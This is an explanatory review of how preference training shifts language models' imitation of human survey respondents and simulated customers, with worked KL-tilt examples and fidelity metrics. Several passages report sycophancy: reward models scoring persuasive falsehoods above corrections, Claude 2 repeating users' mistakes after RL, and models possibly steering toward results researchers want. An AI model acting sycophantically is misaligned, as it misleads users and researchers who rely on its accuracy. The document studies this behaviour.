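# Do preference-trained language models imitate people accurately, and how is the match measured?

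## Preference training and what it means to imitate people

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or word fragment is likely to come next. Social scientists use these models as stand-ins for survey respondents and experimental participants, because real people are slow and expensive to recruit. Software developers use them as simulated customers to test automated service agents. Most models used in these ways have had extra training meant to produce answers that people like, which are not always the answers a person would give.

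Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people and language models play the same customers in τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, describes how the customer gets written instructions with a goal and pursues it by chatting with an AI agent that can look up and change records in a database. Fifty of the tasks involve an airline and 115 involve a shop. In one airline task, the customer wants to change a trip from New York to Chicago, and the agent pulls up the wrong booking. The person playing the customer began politely with "No, sorry", but soon wrote only "No" and then "Wrong reservation", twice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the same customer and met a similar mismatch. It apologised, asked the agent to help find the right booking, and told the agent to add three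 bags to the one that did not match.

A rater asked to pick the better reply would probably like GPT-4o's lines, since they are courteous and written in full sentences. A grader comparing them with real transcripts would check how often customers in that situation apologise to the agent, and might mark the same lines down. One pair of transcripts cannot show which grader is right about customers in general, because Zhou and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a pattern, and their human customers were paid volunteers playing a part. Model developers mostly train for the rater's preference, which is a different measure from resemblance to real customers.

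### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, mostly written by people. They adjust the model so that it puts more probability on the word that actually came next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that might put a high probability on "home" and a low one on "bananas" after "Can you come", and the reverse after "Can you eat". To write text, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. This procedure favours kind or correct continuations only to the extent that people tended to write them.

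Base models are awkward to use because they may extend the pattern of a question instead of answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, notes that a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers fix this with post-training, which is all the training after the first stage. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established this approach at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, using 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, was fine-tuned on about a million examples, most of them written by other language models.

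Lambert explains that developers normally mask the user's side of each conversation at this stage, so the model is trained to predict only what the assistant says. This matters for imitation because a model that later plays a customer has to write the user's side, which it wasn't trained to predict at this stage.

The next stage, preference training, uses data from labellers who compare several answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues gathered such rankings for 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a single score, higher for answers the labellers would probably like. In the step that gives reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) its name, the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty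 keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF differs from supervised fine-tuning in that the model learns from scores on whole answers, including which ones to avoid, instead of copying a particular answer.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler method, known as DPO. It has the same aim as RLHF and uses the same kind of comparisons, but skips the separate reward model and the cycle of writing and scoring. DPO adjusts the language model directly, so that the preferred answer in each pair becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

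Both methods reward answers that people approve of, and they succeed in producing them. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers preferred the largest tuned model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. The researchers say that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of their labellers and of the researchers themselves. Their goal was to make the model helpful, honest and harmless, not lifelike. A developer could use the same method and ask labellers which of two replies sounds more like a real customer, but labellers aren't usually asked that.

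An example from Rafailov and colleagues, who were not writing about simulation, shows how the goals of an assistant and a simulation can conflict. If half of all people believe a misconception, a good assistant should know that but should not assert the misconception in half of its answers, whereas half of a simulated sample of the public should assert it. Papers also use the word "alignment" for both goals. Ouyang and colleagues call next-word prediction misaligned because it differs from following a user's instructions. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, use "behavioral alignment" to mean similarity to what people do, and by that standard a well-behaved assistant may be misaligned.

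Current models also go through reasoning training, which rewards them for getting checkable answers right, as in mathematics. Lambert describes recent recipes that alternate several of these stages, or train specialist models and then teach a single model to reproduce their skills. So comparing a base model with the finished chatbot built on it measures the combined effect of all this training, not the effect of preference training alone.

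### The first simulated samples

The use of language models as human samples took shape in 2022, when Argyle and colleagues worked with OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. For each of thousands of real participants in American political surveys, they wrote a short first-person backstory that included details such as race, gender, age and party. They gave the model the backstory and had it complete the survey answer. They called the results "silicon samples", and used "algorithmic fidelity" to mean how well the relationships among ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model mirror those in human groups. They asked for four kinds of evidence: that readers cannot tell the model's texts from human ones, that readers can work out the backstory from the text, that the text follows naturally from the backstory, and that answers go together in the patterns found in human data. They did not set a threshold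 for passing these tests. One of their three studies cost $29 in model fees, which helps to explain why the idea caught on.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, turned from surveys to experiments. The Turing test asks whether a machine can pass for one person. Their "Turing Experiment" asks whether a model can reproduce the findings from a whole sample of participants, whom they distinguished only by surname and title. They tried four classic studies:

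- the Ultimatum Game, in which a player accepts or rejects an offered share of some money;
- judgments of "garden path" sentences, which are grammatical but look wrong on first reading;
- Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give someone electric shocks;
- the wisdom of crowds, in which many people estimate a quantity.

Because the original studies were probably in the models' training data, the researchers wrote new material for three of the four. The largest model reproduced the first three findings. The fourth study went wrong with some of the newer models, because most simulated participants gave perfectly correct figures for obscure quantities, such as 660 degrees Celsius for the melting point of aluminium. Similarly, GPT-4 wrote a story in which a five-year-old calculates that driving to the moon would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days. Aher and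 colleagues call this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suspect that it comes from training models to be more truthful, because earlier GPT models did not show it. Their explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it, and newer models differ from older ones in more than their post-training.

### Levels of fidelity

In most of this research, fidelity means how closely a model's outputs match human data on a stated measure and at a stated level. The finest level is one person's next choice. A broader level is a group's response distribution, the share of people who give each possible answer. Researchers who run experiments usually care about a treatment effect, which is how much those answers shift when the experimenter changes something.

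An invented example shows how easily these measures can give different results. After a cancelled flight, an airline offers 100 passengers a voucher, and 60 accept. It apologizes to 100 similar passengers before making the same offer, and 70 accept. Three crude simulators model these choices. One always accepts. The other two accept at fixed rates, with the accepting passengers picked at random.

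| | Accept, no apology | Accept, with apology | Effect of apology | Individual choices right, no apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real passengers | 60 | 70 | +10 | |
| Simulator with the right shares | 60 | 70 | +10 | 52 on average |
| Simulator that always accepts | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Simulator that accepts too often | 85 | 95 | +10 | 57 on average |

Of the three simulators, the one that always accepts predicts individual passengers best, but it can't be used to estimate the shares or the effect of apologies. The one with the right shares is ideal for a pollster, although it predicts individual passengers worst. The one that accepts too often would be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether apologies help.

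Real studies show the same split between matching a group's average and matching its individual members. In Argyle and colleagues' data for the 2012 presidential election, GPT-3 gave an average probability of 0.391 of voting for Mitt Romney, against 0.404 among the human respondents. Its agreement with individual respondents depended heavily on how partisan they were. The model's vote matched the respondent's in 97% of cases for strong partisans, whose backstories stated their party and so largely revealed the answer. For pure independents, agreement was 59%, and by 2020 it had fallen to 53%, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues state that they do not claim to simulate specific individuals.

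Other researchers try to imitate individuals. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), describes models that were each given the transcript of a two-hour interview with one of 1,052 people and then had to predict that person's answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews large comparisons of treatment effects in which the simulated effects rose and fell with the human ones but were too large, so a model can get the direction of an effect right and still overestimate its size.

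### Four meanings of "authentic"

Writers on simulation also use words like "authentic" and "realistic" for several kinds of success. One is matching human data, which is mainly what the question of whether preference-trained models imitate people accurately is about.

Imitating people can also mean producing text that readers take for human. Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 write lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans, and showed these to raters along with lists by real survey respondents. Raters judged 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of the model's lists to be human, which is no detectable difference. But they guessed the writer's political leaning correctly 60.1% of the time for human lists and 52.8% for GPT-3's, so the model's lists carried less information about the people they were supposed to represent.

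People who build fictional characters or game companions often use "imitation" to mean staying in character. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of that field, reports that characters tend to slip over many turns of dialogue or when the scene changes. Zhou and colleagues saw an obvious slip, in which a simulated customer opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. But staying in character doesn't guarantee accuracy. A simulated customer who stays gracious through twenty turns of bad service is consistent, but may not resemble any real airline customer.

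In the most demanding sense, imitating people means working by the same mental process. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "alienness" for outputs that look right but come from machinery unlike a human mind. One of its examples is a small language model that does modular addition, the kind used on a clock face, using trigonometric identities. The process may not matter to a pollster who needs a vote share, but it should matter to a psychologist studying how people reason. It should also matter to anyone who wants to simulate a situation for which no human data exist, because a shared mechanism would be a reason to expect the match to hold there too.

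It also matters whom the model is supposed to be. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, distinguish the underlying model, which they treat as a simulator, from the characters it can produce. The friendly, polite assistant is one such character, which companies shape deliberately. Asking a chatbot whether it would take the voucher shows something about the assistant character. Asking it to answer as a tired 58-year-old who has missed a connection tests how well it plays someone else, and asking what share of such passengers would accept tests how well it predicts their behavior. An assistant that never loses its temper might still write a convincing angry passenger or correctly forecast how many passengers will be angry. Anthis and colleagues expect forecasting to improve relative to role-play as developers post-train models more heavily, though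 they say this is not certain.

### Too nice, too alike, too rational

Complaints about simulated people often combine several problems. Zhou and colleagues describe their simulated customers as "excessively cooperative, stylistically uniform", which covers both positivity bias and narrowing. Positivity bias means that simulated people are more polite, satisfied or cooperative than real ones, and narrowing means that they vary less. Aher and colleagues' simulated participants, with their perfect knowledge of aluminium, point to another problem, normative bias, which means that simulated people do what a theory prescribes or a judge would approve of more often than real people do.

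Any of these can occur without the others. If simulated customers are all equally rude, for example, their behavior has narrowed without becoming nicer. Anthis and colleagues cite a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 points, receives them, and gets 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. Models almost always asked for 19 or 20, while people's requests varied widely around a median of 17. The models' requests were narrower but hardly more rational, since anyone who knew the opponent would ask for 19 could ask for 18 and collect 38.

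Niceness and rationality can conflict. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. A purely self-interested player keeps all of it, and an agreeable one gives half away. A model that gives more than people do shows positivity bias. A model that keeps everything shows normative bias by the standard of simple economic theory, but someone judging by what they approve of might call the even split correct. Researchers who report normative bias therefore have to specify which norm they are using.

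Sycophancy is related to positivity bias but differs from it. A sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear, recommending the restaurant to a user who leans towards the restaurant and the movie to one who leans towards the movie. In a simulation, positivity bias affects how the simulated customer treats the airline's agent, while sycophancy is directed at the researcher who wrote the prompt. If that researcher obviously hopes for a furious customer, sycophancy should produce fury, possibly more of it than real customers show. Anthis and colleagues raise the possibility that a model will steer towards the results a researcher seems to want, although they also use "sycophancy" for simulated people who are unrealistically agreeable.

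Sycophancy in that broad sense is one of five obstacles they drew from a review of studies comparing models with people. Another, lack of diversity, is close to narrowing, while alienness concerns how models produce their answers. They use "bias" to mean systematic error about particular social groups, though people sometimes use the word differently. About 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives are men, so a model that assumes an even split avoids a stereotype but misrepresents the population. The last obstacle is generalisation, which concerns whether models stay accurate outside the questions and populations that researchers have already studied. They don't list normative bias as a separate obstacle.

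Anthis and colleagues think all five are tractable and that models are already good enough for pilot studies and exploratory work. Hullman and colleagues also see a place for exploratory uses but are stricter about studies meant to confirm a hypothesis. They think such studies need some human data and a statistical correction for the model's errors, because agreement with human data in one setting cannot rule out systematic error in the next.

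Argyle and colleagues produced the first silicon samples with GPT-3, a base model. Binz and colleagues observe that most studies since have used post-trained models, which are easier to obtain and to prompt. Anthis and colleagues note that developers now release most leading models without public access to the base version. Argyle and colleagues' results are therefore weak evidence of how a current chatbot would answer the same survey.

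## Why training for approval should change the imitation

If an airline's customers reply to an agent's mistake patiently 50% of the time, curtly 30% and angrily 20%, a good simulator of those customers would produce each kind of reply at the same rate. Pretraining pushes a model towards the rates found in its training text. Preference training pushes it towards the replies that raters like. Under ideal conditions, a short formula gives the size of this shift.

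### What pretraining penalises

The usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when they match, and it depends on which one comes first. Write p(x) for the share of people who give reply x, and q(x) for the model's probability of giving it. The forward KL divergence, from people to model, is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

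The sum runs over all possible replies and weights each one by how often people give it. The reverse KL divergence, D(q‖p), swaps the two distributions, so it weights each reply by how often the model gives it.

Suppose a simulator never produces an angry reply and keeps the other two in proportion, at 62.5% patient and 37.5% curt. The forward divergence is infinite, because the angry term divides 0.20 by zero. The reverse divergence is only 0.22, because people also write both kinds of reply that the simulator produces.

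Pretraining minimises the forward divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes standard supervised training as minimising the divergence from the training data to the model, which is the same as raising the probability of the text that actually came next. Pretraining therefore penalises a base model for missing any kind of reply, however rude, in proportion to how often that reply appears in the data.

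### The reward tilt

RLHF has a different target. It looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β · D(π‖π0)

Here π0 is the model before this stage, and r(x) is the reward model's score for reply x. The number β sets how heavily training penalises the new model for moving away from π0.

Without the penalty, the best possible model would give only the highest-scoring reply, every time. Korbak and colleagues point out that better exploration or a better reward model wouldn't help, since the result holds even when the scores capture people's preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best possible model is

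π*(x) = π0(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's reward, then divides by Z so that the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π0(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves −β · D(π‖π*) + β log Z. The last term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof. DPO aims at the same optimum using a different method.

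If the airline's patient replies get a reward of 1, curt ones 0 and angry ones −1, and β is 1, the formula multiplies 0.50 by 2.718, leaves 0.30 unchanged and multiplies 0.20 by 0.368. The results are 1.359, 0.300 and 0.074, which sum to 1.733. Dividing each result by the sum gives the β = 1 row below.

| | Patient | Curt | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
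| β = 2 | 0.662 | 0.241 | 0.097 |
| β = 1 | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99997 | 0.00003 | 0.0000000008 |

At β = 1, the share of angry customers drops from one in five to about one in 24. At β = 0.1, there are almost none. The drop depends on the reward gap divided by β, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The patient reply is the most common one in every row, so a score based only on the most common reply would not show the change.

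### How far the distribution can collapse

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the old model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. On this reading, the penalty keeps the model fluent and varied. They assume that training gets close to π*, which a real network may be unable to represent exactly. They also say their account doesn't yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments or give developers a way to set β.

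Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, draw a gloomier conclusion from the same formula. They want a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. They connect these preferences to rewards with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the chance that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2)). They also assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the exact optimum. With two answers and β = 1, the trained model's odds of giving an answer equal the old model's odds multiplied by the odds that a person prefers that answer. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges, and the old model already says "apples" 80% of the time, the trained model says it 90% of the time.

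The error comes from combining the old model's probabilities with people's preferences, and it remains even when the reward model is perfect. If the old model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the trained model almost never gives the other, even if some people prefer it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. They checked two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, for the conditions that produce it by generating pairs of responses to the same prompt. The old model's relative probabilities for the two responses were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because a response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, which makes a long response far less probable than a short one.

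Their remedy replaces the usual penalty with one that favours varied output. It cut the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% in one model and 41% in the other. But this would not make a simulated airline customer accurate. If 90% of raters prefer the patient reply, a model that matches their preferences perfectly will make 90% of its simulated customers patient, when only half of real customers are.

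GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what the optimum implies for any pair of answers:

log( π*(x1) / π*(x2) ) = log( π0(x1) / π0(x2) ) + ( r(x1) − r(x2) ) / β

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a value the researchers describe as common, the answer with the higher reward ends up about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely. If the rewards are equal, the ratio of the answers' probabilities stays the same whatever β is. So rewarding every correct answer equally never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. Like Xiao and colleagues, the researchers prove this for the exact optimum.

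They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured before this training. This collapse is more severe than their theorem predicts, since the optimum would keep the original mix, so something in the training process, and not only its target, must have contributed. On open-ended chat prompts, however, ordinary reward training hardly changed the average number of distinct answers from another small model. It went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with another, well within the margin of error.

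*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that had some under the old model, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. Both this result and the earlier one are correct, but they use the word "collapse" differently. In the bottom row of the table, the angry reply still has a probability above zero, but a researcher would have to simulate about 1.2 billion customers to expect one angry reply.

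Researchers also disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which deals with training on reasoning problems, attributes it to the reverse KL divergence, which reinforces the first good solution that training finds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also treat the type of divergence as an important and neglected factor. GX-Chen and colleagues find that it matters less than β, the rewards and the old model's probabilities, and that switching to a forward KL penalty does not by itself give varied answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. All four papers start from the same loss of variety, so for simulation the dispute mainly affects which repair to try.

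The formula describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, but developers may stop well before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. The table is therefore a guide to the direction of the change and what makes it larger, but it is not a forecast for a particular chatbot.

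### What raters reward

Whether pleasant replies score higher than angry ones depends on the people who supply the comparisons, not on the mathematics. Two studies have looked at what their choices favour.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model used these labels to predict which response the human rater had chosen, and it was right for 71.3% of the pairs not used to fit it. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though raters also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage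 points.

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect when β is small. If a response wins 56% of comparisons because it agrees with the user, the Bradley–Terry–Luce model gives it a reward advantage of about 0.24. That advantage raises the response's odds by about a quarter at β = 1 and makes them 11 times higher at β = 0.1.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply agreeing with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with an explanation did much better, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were the most convincing of thousands of attempts, so these figures show that a reward model can reward a persuasive falsehood, but they don't measure how often such text comes up.

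During reinforcement learning against that reward model, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

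More recent support comes from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 open checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different points in training. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every post-trained checkpoint did so to some extent. Because the checkpoints covered supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, models seem to start giving way before they are trained on raters' preferences.

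Sycophancy is also hard to measure. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it in the literature and criticised researchers for not checking whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. Developers can act to reduce sycophancy, too. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites an account of the April 2025 rollback of a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and of a training reward aimed specifically at reducing sycophancy. Figures from 2023 are therefore good evidence of what raters' choices can encourage, but not of how sycophantic a current model is.

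Raters may also favour text simply because it is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and tie it to psychological findings that people like things they have met before or can process easily. They model the reward as

r(x) = true quality + α · log π0(x)

plus noise, where a positive α means that raters give extra credit to text that a base model finds probable. To estimate α they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses, in which both answers had the same correctness rating. The answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07.

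Putting this reward into the tilt formula raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, so common answers become more likely relative to rare ones, even when all are equally good. If raters had no preference among the airline's three kinds of reply, an α of 0.57 and a β of 1 would change their shares from 50, 30 and 20% to roughly 59, 27 and 14%. With β at 0.1, the share of patient replies would be about 97%.

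These percentages are only illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per word fragment, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so their estimate can't be used in it directly. Matching the pairs on correctness also leaves other differences between the answers. A conventional answer may be clearer or better organised, and a rater who scores it higher for that reason isn't showing a bias. The finding that raters favour typical text is solid for this dataset, but it is still unclear how much of that preference is due to familiarity alone.

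### Nicer, narrower, more correct

Positivity bias follows from the tilt if raters prefer pleasant behaviour and that preference carries over when the model plays somebody else. Raters mostly judge an assistant's replies, and they may not want a customer to be as patient as an assistant. The carry-over is plausible because the same network writes both parts, but the preference data can't establish it. If sycophancy carries over, simulated customers should give way to the agent in particular, much as the customer played by GPT-4o did when it added bags to the wrong booking.

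The theory suggests that a small β, large differences in reward and a preference for typical text make the output less varied. But tilting the output toward higher rewards doesn't always narrow it. Suppose the service is so bad that 50% of customers are angry, 30% are curt and 20% are patient. With the same rewards as before and β = 3, the shares become 38%, 32% and 30%. The simulated customers are then both nicer and more varied than the real ones.

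A reward for pleasantness and typicality bias are hard to tell apart when most people are polite, but they predict opposite errors for the same bad airline. The reward should make its simulated customers more patient than the real ones, while typicality bias should make them angrier, because anger is now the common response. If the simulated customers are too patient, typicality bias cannot be the full explanation.

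Training produces a normative bias only if it rewards doing the right thing. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) argue that raters approve of cooperative and fair behaviour, whereas people in real negotiations bluff and retaliate. They predict that post-training will make a model better at forecasting human choices in simple situations where people roughly follow the norm, and worse in long interactions where people react to what the other side has done.

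A reward for correct answers should have an even stronger effect. Suppose one person in ten knows the melting point of aluminium, and one in ten of a base model's simulated people gives the right figure. With a reward of 1 for the right figure, 0 for any other answer and β = 0.1, more than 99.9% of them will give it after training. This would produce the hyper-accuracy that Aher and colleagues saw, provided that training on the assistant's own answers also changes the answers of the people it simulates.

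### Gaps in the argument

The tilt formula compares a trained model with the model it started from, not with people. The two comparisons agree only if the starting model was accurate, which there are good reasons to doubt. Korbak and colleagues note that the training data come mainly from uncurated material posted online by users, which heavily over-represents some viewpoints. A base model learns from what people write, and an angry passenger has more reason to post about a flight than a contented one.

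The tilt can even improve accuracy when the base model starts out inaccurate. In the original airline example, 50% of real customers are patient, 30% curt and 20% angry. If a base model learned about them from online complaints and produced those replies at 20, 30 and 50%, reward training with β = 1 would move it to about 53, 29 and 18%, which is close to the true shares. The raters knew nothing about the airline's customers, but their preference for patience happened to cancel the bias in the complaints. A post-trained model that matches a survey better than its base model may have benefited from a similar coincidence, and the improvement might not carry over to another question.

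The raters aren't a cross-section of the public either. Korbak and colleagues point out that most RLHF studies up to 2022 recruited crowdworkers only from the United States, or from the United States and Southeast Asia. Labellers also often disagree with each other. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, they agreed 72% of the time. Where tastes differ between groups, the tastes that training favours depend on whom the developer hired.

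Rewards also depend on the prompt. Someone who asks for a scene with a furious passenger will presumably mark down a gracious one, so preference data with many such requests could teach a model to play difficult people well. A developer could also reward accurate imitation directly, so the objection to preference training applies only to rewards that favor something else. *MaD-RL* (2026), for instance, bases its reward on how closely the frequencies in a batch of answers match a target distribution.

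In standard RLHF, the starting model π0 has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning. This stage minimises the forward KL divergence, as pretraining does, but towards a set of example answers. If those answers are uniformly polite and correct, a model can become so by imitating them faithfully, before preference training begins. Testing the tilt therefore requires comparing the same model immediately before and after preference training.

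## How fidelity is scored against human data

Researchers who compare a model before and after preference training need a score that responds to the change. Some common measures show a large loss of fidelity in the airline simulator under reward training with β = 1, while others show no change or even an improvement.

The table shows scores for this simulator and three others. One gives the replies in exactly the right shares, one never replies angrily, and one gives each reply a third of the time. None of them has any information about individual customers.

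| | Exact shares | After reward training | Never angry | Equal thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient / curt / angry (%) | 50 / 30 / 20 | 78.4 / 17.3 / 4.2 | 62.5 / 37.5 / 0 | 33.3 each |
| Accuracy, most probable reply | 50% | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Accuracy, reply drawn at random | 38% | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Negative log-likelihood (nats) | 1.03 | 1.28 | infinite | 1.10 |
| Correlation with human shares | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | undefined |
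| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.284 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| Score S | 100 | −71 | −20 | 0 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 1.05 |

### Accuracy and likelihood

Accuracy is the proportion of human responses that a model predicts correctly. Researchers usually count the model's most probable answer as its prediction. Reward training leaves that answer unchanged, so accuracy stays at 50%. If researchers instead draw one simulated reply at random for each customer, the expected accuracy is Σ p(x) · q(x), where p(x) is the share of humans who give answer x and q(x) is the model's share. Reward training raises this from 38% to 45%, so a model can score higher by giving less varied answers, as the simulator that always accepted the voucher did.

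Negative log-likelihood (NLL) uses the probability that the model gave to what each person actually did. For n human responses it is

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ)

A lower score is better, and the score is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The lowest possible average for the airline's customers is the entropy of their replies, 1.03 nats. Reward training raises the score to 1.28, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to customers' real replies falls from 36% to 28%. The simulator that gives every reply equal probability scores better than the reward-trained one, at 1.10.

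Binz and colleagues use negative log-likelihood (NLL) to score models on transcripts of psychology experiments, where a response may be a single key press. Raw values from different tasks are hard to compare, since a choice among ten options is harder to predict than a choice between two. They therefore divide the difference between a post-trained model and its base model by a standard deviation, and report the result as an effect size. Base models may have some advantage on NLL, because pretraining minimises it on other text.

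Accuracy and NLL are more informative together. If post-training only made a model's answers more predictable, as in the airline example, NLL would get worse while accuracy stayed the same or rose. Binz and colleagues found that accuracy fell too, so greater predictability cannot fully explain the loss of fidelity they found.

Like the forward KL divergence, NLL is infinite for the never-angry simulator. Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but a few answers with very low probabilities can still dominate the score. Calculating NLL also requires the model's probabilities, which most companies offering models online reveal only for the most likely words, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026).

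### Correlation and the direction of effects

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The usual coefficient, r, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations, so doubling every number in one set leaves r unchanged. After reward training, the human and simulated shares of the three kinds of reply still correlate at 0.99, even though the simulated replies have lost most of their anger.

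Correlation is more useful across many experiments, where it shows whether those with larger effects in people also have larger effects in simulation. Hullman and colleagues cite two such comparisons, one of 70 experiments with a correlation of roughly 0.85 and one of 156 with a correlation of roughly 0.5. Correlation doesn't measure whether the simulated effects are the right size, so a simulator that doubled every human effect would still score 1.

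Some researchers check only whether a simulated effect has the right direction and is statistically significant. In the comparison of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects by this test. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulator that produces significant effects nearly everywhere will replicate most real ones, so the replication rate means little without the false-positive rate.

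### Distance between distributions

Total variation distance (TVD) adds up the gaps between human and simulated shares and halves the total:

TVD(P,Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between simulated and real replies runs from 0 to 1. It is the smallest share of simulated customers who would have to switch replies for their mix of replies to match that of the real customers. After reward training, the simulator's distance is 0.284, so about 28 in 100 simulated customers would have to switch. A simulator that gives each of the three replies equally often is closer to the real customers, with 17 in 100 having to switch.

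Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, turn TVD into a score by comparing the model with a uniform guess U, which gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 · (1 − TVD(P,Q) / TVD(P,U))

A perfect match scores 100 and a uniform guess scores 0. The reward-trained airline simulator gets 100 · (1 − 0.2844/0.1667), or about −71.

SimBench combines 20 datasets of survey answers, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other questions. Its published scores use a modified formula because S is undefined when people are evenly split and TVD(P,U) is zero. Hu and colleagues instead divide by the average of TVD(P,U) over a whole dataset. This average is 0.335 across the part of SimBench that covers general populations. With that denominator, the reward-trained simulator would score +15 on the airline question and a uniform guess would score +50. A uniform guess still scores zero over a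 whole dataset, but on a single question a model can score above zero and be worse than a uniform guess.

Hu and colleagues preferred TVD to KL divergence because it stays finite when a model rules out an answer that some people give. That leniency lets TVD rate the never-angry simulator (0.200) as closer to the human data than the reward-trained one (0.284), which still produces a few angry customers. NLL ranks them the other way round, and it is the better measure for a developer who wants to know whether an agent can cope with angry customers.

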